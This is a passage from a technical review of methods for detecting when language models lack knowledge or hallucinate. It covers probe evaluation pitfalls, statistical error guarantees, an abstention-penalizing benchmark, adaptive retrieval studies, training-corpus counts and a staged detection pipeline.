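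These results are a reason for caution about the four datasets, but they don't prove that most detectors are useless. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a detector as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the baseline's. But two methods can get the same score in different ways, so measuring how much a detector adds to the baseline would be a better test. HaluBench's labels come from an automatic judge, so the trained probes may partly have learned the judge's tendencies. RAGTruth's held-out part has only about 100 answers, so chance alone can shift an AUROC by 0.1. RAGTruth also doesn't measure knowledge gaps, since a model can misreport a document about a subject it knows well.

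A detector can also take a shortcut when related examples appear in both the training and the test data. Kirin found that this inflated the results of an earlier paper, which took several examples from each source item and split them at random. All answers to a question, and all rewordings of it, should therefore stay on the same side of the split. In an earlier version of the math test, Kirin also cut off each solution where the correct number first appeared, so that the probe couldn't read it. But only some solutions contained that number, so where the text ended depended on the label.

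Kirin controls for difficulty by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which works only for questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This leaves out confident errors, because the model never gives a right answer to compare them with. It also needs a lot of data if the model is usually right, and Kirin's test on grade-school math was inconclusive for this reason.

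Rewording a question while keeping its meaning shows whether a detector responds to the fact or to the phrasing. If the model gives the same answer to both versions, the detector's verdict should rarely change. Testing on new datasets and models shows whether the result holds beyond the original experiment. Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the two trained probes on 12 models from six families, and the probes averaged about 0.88 on HaluBench. Many other papers test only one or two models, which makes it hard to tell a general signal from a quirk of one model.

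### A guarantee on the error rate

A detector's past error rate is only an estimate of its future one, but held-out data can turn it into a guarantee. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, treat detection as a hypothesis test, a standard statistical procedure for limiting false alarms. A simple version starts from the assumption that the model knows the answer, and rejects it only if the detector's score would be unusual for a known fact:

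1. Collect n questions that the model can answer and that played no part in building the detector.
2. Run the detector on a new question.
3. Count the held-out questions with a score at least as high as the new one, and call this number m.
4. Compute p = (m + 1)/(n + 1), and flag the question if p is at most 0.10.

If three of 99 held-out questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 4/100, or 0.04, and the system flags the new question. On average, this procedure flags at most 10% of known facts, however good the detector is. A useless detector would also flag only about 10% of the gaps.

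The guarantee limits false alarms among known facts, but it doesn't ensure that most warnings are correct. In the set with 50 gaps, a 10% false-alarm rate means up to 95 false alarms, so even a detector that found every gap could have a precision of only 34%.

Users may care more about the answers that the system lets through. Suppose someone fixes a cut-off, lets the model answer 200 held-out questions that pass it, and finds 10 errors. The observed error rate is 5%, but the binomial distribution gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 8.3% for the true rate. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 held-out answers without an error.

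Trying many cut-offs on the same data and reporting the best one invalidates the guarantee. If 20 independent cut-offs each had a 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Choosing the cut-off on one part of the data and checking it on another avoids this problem, as does correcting for multiple testing.

All these guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the held-out ones. If an employer tests a detector on questions about company policy, but staff then ask about tax law, the limit no longer applies.

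### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

A model that can abstain acts as its own detector, and a benchmark can test this by treating a wrong answer as worse than no answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, instruct models to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a), and

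net score = 100 · (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model has a better than even chance of being right. The score runs from −100 to 100. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question.

The table shows five results. Where Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark, reports only some of a result's figures, the rest are calculated from the formulas. "Neither" covers partial answers and abstentions.

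| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

At launch, GPT-5 had higher accuracy than Claude 4.1 Opus but a lower net score, because it guessed far more often. The best net score on the original version later rose from 4.8 to 44, the score of GPT-6 Astra. Most of this progress came from the models' greater knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions than Fable 5, but its right and wrong answers increased by about the same number, so its net score didn't change.

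Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67 on version 1.1, whose scores are not comparable with those on the original. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version cuts the number of questions from 6,000 to 3,000, dropping those that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on it. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to only 12% of all questions, but of the questions it doesn't get right, it gives a wrong answer to more than half. For Gemini 4 Carbon that share is only 4%, so the model with the best net score is not the one that best avoids false statements.

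Artificial Analysis also checked whether models do better on its published questions, which they might have seen in training. Across 86 models, net scores on public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. However, Jackson and colleagues tested candidate questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough, so a score of 79% doesn't mean a model knows 79% of the facts in these fields.

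If Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of 57%, it answers wrongly in 57% of the cases where it isn't correct and avoids a false answer in the other 43%. That 43% corresponds to a detector's recall. The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms, because an abstention looks the same whether the model lacked the fact or could have given it. To measure false alarms, a tester would have to ask the declined questions again, insist on an answer, and count how many the model gets right.

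## Which approach does better when the two are compared directly?

A model's own signals usually predict its failures better than simple outside statistics such as page views, but counts from its training text can catch errors about rare names that those signals miss. Most direct comparisons come from adaptive retrieval, in which a system decides for each question whether to search for documents or let the model answer from memory. Searching for a fact the model already knows wastes time and may replace a right answer with a wrong one, while skipping a search the model needs leaves it without the fact.

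### To search or to answer from memory

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 uncertainty methods with eight systems built to decide when a model should retrieve information. The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a keyword search over Wikipedia, and 500 questions from each of six datasets. Natural Questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA contain mostly simple questions, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue contain questions that combine several facts.

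With the uncertainty methods, which are intrinsic, the model first answered from memory. A small classifier, trained on other questions from the same dataset, then used the uncertainty score to decide whether to search once and answer again. The purpose-built systems work in various ways:

- **SeaKR** reads the model's hidden states, so it is intrinsic.
- **DRAGIN** is also intrinsic. It monitors token probabilities and attention while the model writes, and can search several times with a new query each time.
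- **AdaptiveRAG** is extrinsic. A separate small model reads the question and chooses between no search, one search and several.

The table averages the published results over the three datasets of each type. EigValLaplacian measures how much several sampled answers split into separate groups. The perfect detector searches exactly when the model's own answer would be wrong.

| Method | Correct, simple | Correct, multi-step | AUROC, simple | AUROC, multi-step | Searches per question |
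|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 23.7% | – | – | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 29.5% | – | – | 1 |
| Mean token entropy | 48.7% | 29.6% | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| EigValLaplacian | 48.9% | 29.9% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| SeaKR | 44.3% | 31.3% | 0.73 | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 34.0% | 0.56 | 0.49 | 2.5 |
| AdaptiveRAG | 47.0% | 33.6% | 0.54 | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| Perfect detector | 56.8% | 37.5% | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

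SeaKR was the best of these at detecting gaps on simple questions, but it gave fewer right answers than searching every time. DRAGIN detected gaps on multi-step questions no better than chance, yet gave the most right answers. This is partly because the final answer also depends on what the search finds. DRAGIN searches repeatedly and rewrites its queries, which helps when a question needs several documents. The purpose-built systems also used their own prompts, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the decision to search.

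Better detection also makes no difference if the right decision is nearly always the same. On SQuAD, searching raised accuracy from 17.6% to 31.2%, so the classifiers learned to search for at least 95% of the questions. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 there and EigValLaplacian only 0.57, but both ended with 31.4% of answers correct. On MuSiQue, one search didn't help (10.6% correct without it and 10.0% with it), so even when a method correctly detected that the model didn't know an answer, searching usually didn't supply it. Across the 27 uncertainty methods, the rankings for detection and for final answers had a correlation of only 0.65.

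The gains over always searching are small. On Natural Questions, the best uncertainty method answered 51.2% of questions correctly, compared with 49.6% for always searching, a difference of eight questions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues stress that uncertainty methods need at most two model calls per question, while a system called Rowen needs up to 80. However, their call counts equal one plus the number of searches, so they seem to leave out the extra samples that methods such as EigValLaplacian require.

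### How much a search decision can gain

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, points out that searching adds uncertainty when documents are irrelevant or contradictory, and is useful only if it removes more than it adds. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, turn a similar idea into a limit. Call the share of questions on which documents turn a wrong answer into a right one the rescue rate, and the share on which they do the opposite the harm rate. Compared with the better of always and never searching,

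largest possible gain = min(rescue rate, harm rate)

Qwen3-8B answered TriviaQA questions with passages from two sources. The first was a small pool for each question that usually contained the answer. Adding five of these passages corrected 33.7% of the answers and made 3.7% wrong, so choosing perfectly when to search could add only 3.7 points to the accuracy of always searching. The second source, an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages, corrected 14.7% and made 13.2% wrong, so perfect choices could add 13.2 points. With this index, searching only when the model's answer had a low probability gained 5.1 points over the best simple policy with the same limit on passages. For the larger Qwen3-32B, adding five Wikipedia passages to every question lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 61.6%.

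Such a system also has to generate an answer before it can decide whether to search. For the 8B model, this took 107 milliseconds, while searching for one Wikipedia passage and answering took 132. The system is therefore faster than always reading one passage only if it skips the search for at least 81% of questions. A hidden-state probe could avoid most of this extra time because it doesn't need a generated answer.

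In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) found a similar trade-off with commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each model gave a provisional answer and a confidence, and the system searched if the confidence was below a threshold. The average F1 for word overlap with the reference answer was 0.401 without search, 0.467 when the system always searched and 0.483 with this rule. Compared with always searching, the rule retrieved 20% fewer passages but used 28% more tokens. Confidence was a weak predictor of whether a search would improve the answer (AUROC 0.63). For GPT-5.5, the threshold that worked best on validation questions was 100%, so the system searched for at least 95.8% of questions in every dataset.

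Some commercial products already decide when to search. Pathirage (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five models 400 questions, some about widely known facts and others about news from after their training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on over 90% of the news questions and 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 20% of the news questions and often abstained instead. GPT-5 mini's and Grok's scores for handling news questions fell from about 0.72 to between 0.57 and 0.58 when the questions contained no explicit time cue. These models seem to decide when to search partly from wording that suggests a recent event, which a question about an obscure nineteenth-century fact would lack.

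### Predictors that never consult the model

An extrinsic predictor can use the question alone to decide whether to search. In 2023, Mallen and colleagues proposed searching only if the subject's Wikipedia page had fewer views than a fixed threshold. This beat searching every time on PopQA, their set of about 14,000 questions with popularity scores. In *When to Retrieve*, Labruna, Campos and Azkune (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to request a document when it needed one, and got comparable results without page views. The model requested a document for 82–84% of PopQA questions. It answered 33% of these correctly with a document and 10–15% without. It answered about 62% of the remaining questions correctly from memory, and would have done worse on them with a document.

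Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, used a much wider range of outside signals. A program identifies the people, places and things in the question, then looks up how many views their Wikipedia pages get, how many facts Wikidata lists about them, and how often they appear in a large collection of web text. Another signal is the type of question, such as a comparison or a count, which a small classifier recognizes. (They also count a confidence score that Llama gave in advance as external, but stated confidence is an intrinsic signal.)

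The results are directly comparable with those of Moskvoretskii and colleagues because both studies used the same model, search engine and datasets. The table shows accuracy averaged over all six datasets, and compute per question on Natural Questions in petaFLOPs (quadrillions of arithmetic operations).

| Signal | Correct | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Page views | 38.5% | 0.018 |
| Wikidata counts | 38.3% | 0.018 |
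| Frequency in web text | 38.7% | 0.018 |
| Question type | 38.2% | 0.018 |
| Maximum token entropy | 39.4% | 0.027 |
| EigValLaplacian | 39.4% | 0.105 |
| DRAGIN | 41.1% | 0.261 |
| SeaKR | 37.8% | 0.350 |
| Always search | 38.4% | Not given |

Marina and colleagues conclude that outside signals match uncertainty methods, but they base this on the best outside signal for each dataset. On average, each outside signal scored about a point below the uncertainty methods and about the same as searching every time. The outside signals did save about a fifth of the searches, mostly on TriviaQA, where searching lowered accuracy. The frequency signal led to a search on only 4% of TriviaQA questions but on 84–99% of questions in every other dataset. Since the researchers trained a separate classifier for each dataset, each classifier may mainly have learned whether searching helps on its dataset.

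The paper also reports that outside signals beat uncertainty methods on complex questions. The main evidence is from MuSiQue, where a combination of all the outside signals reached 12.2% and the best uncertainty method reached 10.6%, again a difference of eight questions. The combination requires first retrieving documents for every question, because one of its signals is how relevant those documents are.

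The outside signals have a clearer advantage in compute. Almost all of their compute goes to writing the final answer, while entropy needs about 1.5 times as much in total and EigValLaplacian almost six times as much.

### Counting names in the training text

Page views measure how many people look something up, which is only a rough guide to what a model was trained on. *LMEnt* found that the number of training passages containing both the subject and the answer tracks a model's accuracy on PopQA better than page views do. This count requires a candidate answer, so a system can use it only to check an answer the model has already given.

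Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, built a system around such counts. They used OLMo 2, a family of open models whose developers published the four trillion tokens of training text. The system makes two checks:

1. Before the model answers, count how often the names in the question occur in the training text. If the average is below 1,000, search for documents first.
2. After each sentence, extract the pairs of names that it links. If a pair never occurs within 1,000 tokens of each other, search again and rewrite the sentence.

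On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 13-billion-weight model gave exactly the right answer to 41.7% of questions, compared with 29.7% for the best system based on internal signals. The advantage was clearest for names that appeared at most ten times in the training text, where two systems that use internal signals, DRAGIN and FLARE, did hardly better than a model without search. The internal methods were more competitive for names that appeared between 11 and 1,000 times.

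The systems also write different search queries and revise their answers differently, so this comparison doesn't test detection alone. Using only the first check gives cleaner evidence. With the 7-billion-weight model and the original question as the query, the first check led to 0.76 searches per question and 27.6% correct answers, while searching once for every question gave 23.7%.

The counts can also help with models whose training text is secret, presumably because many models learn from similar web pages. Using OLMo's training text in place of GPT-5-chat's, QuCo-RAG raised GPT-5-chat's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA to 59.7%, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative.

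A missing pair can be a false alarm if the training text uses another form of the name, such as "NYC" instead of "New York City". Missed errors are harder to avoid than false alarms. Obama and Chicago appear together constantly, so the second check would accept the claim that Obama was born there. Both internal probes and corpus counts can therefore miss errors that link a popular subject to something often mentioned with it.

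### Gaps that models share

Another external method uses what researchers have learned about a different model. Aijaz and colleagues tested this in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, along with several ways to find gaps that need fewer resources. Their test had one question in Arabic and one in English for each of 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. Each of the five models, which have 8 to 120 billion weights, lacked most of the facts, including at least 58% of the most popular tenth.

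| Method | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the facts another model lacks | Precision 0.76–0.99 | 4–22 points above flagging everything |
| Grade one sampled answer | Precision 0.91–0.97 | 0.71–0.88 for flagging everything |
| Linear probe, before the answer | AUROC 0.89–0.95 | At most 0.60 for popularity |

The last row gives one of the most direct comparisons between an internal and an external signal. On the same questions, a probe on hidden states separated known from unknown facts far better than popularity did. But the probe's test was easier because it left out weakly known facts and included unknown facts only when all eight answers were wrong. Aijaz and colleagues ruled out question length as an explanation, but they didn't test a classifier that uses only the question's words, and such a classifier did well on SelfAware.

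The precision figures are high in large part because gaps are so common. If two models each lacked a random 90% of the facts, 81% of the facts would be missing from both models and 99% from at least one, so their gaps would overlap by 81/99, or 82%. Their known facts would overlap by only 1/19, or about 5%. The observed overlaps between models from different developers were 75–91% for gaps and 16–61% for known facts. In the Arabic data, gaps overlapped 1.1 to 1.6 times as much as they would by chance, and known facts 5 to 12 times as much. The paper's title is therefore right about the absolute overlap, but relative to chance, the models' known facts overlap more than their gaps do.

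The single-answer method also depends on the reference answer, which is needed to grade the sample. It can therefore label a dataset with little compute, but it can't detect a gap in a new question. Grading one answer identified about 99% of the unknown facts but, judging from the published figures, also flagged somewhat under a quarter of the other facts. At those rates, if 5% of the facts in a dataset were unknown, the method's precision would be below 20%. Aijaz and colleagues needed at least four answers to tell known facts from weakly known ones.

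### What the map cost

Aijaz and colleagues measured cost in node-hours, each an hour on a machine with eight H100 GPUs. Eight answers to all 1.58 million questions took about 7 node-hours for Llama 3.1 8B, 39 for Gemma 4 12B, and an estimated 250–350 for each of the two models that reason before answering. For Gemma 4 12B, they estimate that these shortcuts would reduce the cost:

- One answer to every question, with more only where the first is right, would take about 7 node-hours.
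- A probe on every question, with four answers only where it suggests knowledge or is unsure, would take about 3.

The estimate of 3 assumes that the probe works as well on the whole collection as on the clear cases it was tested on, which nobody has checked. Reusing another model's results requires no new answers, but it works only for questions that the other model has already answered.

Longer reasoning added little knowledge. When gpt-oss-120B used about 20 times as many reasoning tokens, the share of facts it knew in Arabic rose from 11.5% to 16.1%. Gemma 4 12B and gpt-oss-120B also reasoned about twice as long on facts they did not know as on facts they knew.

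The researchers then simulated a router, a program that decides whether to send a question to the model. It samples one answer from the model and lets the model answer again only if that sample is correct. These are the results for Gemma 4 12B in Arabic.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Answer after a correct draw | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
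| Same, but retrieve instead of abstaining | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The router cuts wrong answers by a factor of 56, but it does so by checking the first draw against the correct answer. A real router would have to use a detector instead. Suppose that a probe let through 80% of the questions that the model would get right and 13% of those it would get wrong, which is compatible with an AUROC of about 0.92. The model would then answer 6.8% of all questions correctly and 11.7% wrongly, so most of its answers would still be wrong. The retrieval result is also an upper bound, because it assumes that the search always returns the passage the question came from.

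The corpus covers a single subject area. The automatic grader misjudged an estimated 5–13% of the answers, mostly by rejecting correct ones, so the measured share of gaps is somewhat too high. A strong model answering everyday questions would have far fewer gaps, and its remaining errors might overlap less with another model's.

### The methods side by side

| Method | Access needed | When it gives a verdict | Cost per question | Typical failure |
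|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page views, graph counts | Public statistics | Before the answer | Almost none | Obscure facts about popular subjects |
| Counts from training text | An index of the text or a similar one | Before and during the answer | Milliseconds per lookup | Alternative names, false links between names that often occur together |
| Another model's known gaps | Its graded answers to the same questions | Before the answer | None | New questions |
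| Hidden-state probe | Weights and labeled examples | Before or after the answer | One pass over the text | New kinds of question, associated errors |
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | After the answer | One answer | Confident errors |
| Stated confidence | Text | With the answer | One answer | Scores bunched near 100% |
| Semantic entropy | Text | After several answers | About ten extra answers | Repeated errors, several right answers |
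| A second model | Text from both models | After the answer | One or more answers from the second model | Errors that both models make |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Text and a source | After the answer | Searches and several model calls | Missing or wrong sources |

### Cheap signals first

Since the methods fail in different ways, a system can use one that needs little compute for every question and one that needs more only where the first is inconclusive. In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) sample ten answers from a model and measure how much the answers agree. The system accepts the answer if agreement is high and flags it if agreement is low. If agreement is in between, a second model answers the question ten times, and the system checks whether its answers agree with the first model's.

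With Llama 3 70B as the second model, this raised the average AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on the dataset. Keeping 95% of that gain required consulting the second model on 72–87% of the questions, which saves little. Keeping 70% of the gain required consulting it on 40–49%. The procedure also misses any error that the first model repeats ten times, because that question never reaches the second model. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* instead gives each step of a long chain of reasoning a single score, which combines the model's own signals with a measure of how well the document collection covers the names in that step.

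For an organization that runs its own model, a staged procedure could look like this:

1. Read a risk score from a probe before the model writes anything. Without access to the weights, use token entropy, or two answers with stated confidence.
2. If the risk is low, let the model answer. If it is high, search for documents.
3. If the risk is in between, put the question to a second model. Keep the answer if the two models agree, and search if they don't.
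4. Check a random tenth of the low-risk answers against documents.

Suppose the model is asked 1,000 questions, knows the answers to 700, and gets the other 300 wrong. With made-up but plausible error rates, the questions might divide as follows.

| Result | Known facts | Gaps | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 560 | 40 | Answer |
| Medium risk, models agree | 90 | 10 | Answer |
| Medium risk, models disagree | 20 | 70 | Search |
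| High risk | 30 | 180 | Search |

The system consults the second model 190 times and searches 300 times. It catches 250 of the 300 gaps, and the error rate among the answers from memory falls from 30% to about 7% (50 of 700). Of the 50 gaps it misses, 40 are in the low-risk group, where only the random checks can find them. Checking 60 of the 600 answers in that group should turn up about four errors. Four errors in 60 are consistent with a true error rate of up to about 15%, so it takes several rounds of checks to notice that the probe is getting worse.

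Whether the staged system beats searching every time depends on the search engine. If documents supply the right answer for 80% of the gaps but make the model get wrong 10% of the questions it could already answer, the staged system gets 650 + 45 + 200 = 895 questions right, while constant search gets 630 + 240 = 870. If documents cause errors on only 2% of the questions the model could already answer, the staged system gets 899 right and constant search gets 926, but constant search needs 700 more searches. To find out which case applies, an organization can have the model answer a few hundred labeled questions both with and without documents. Dong and colleagues used 400 in their test of such a pilot.
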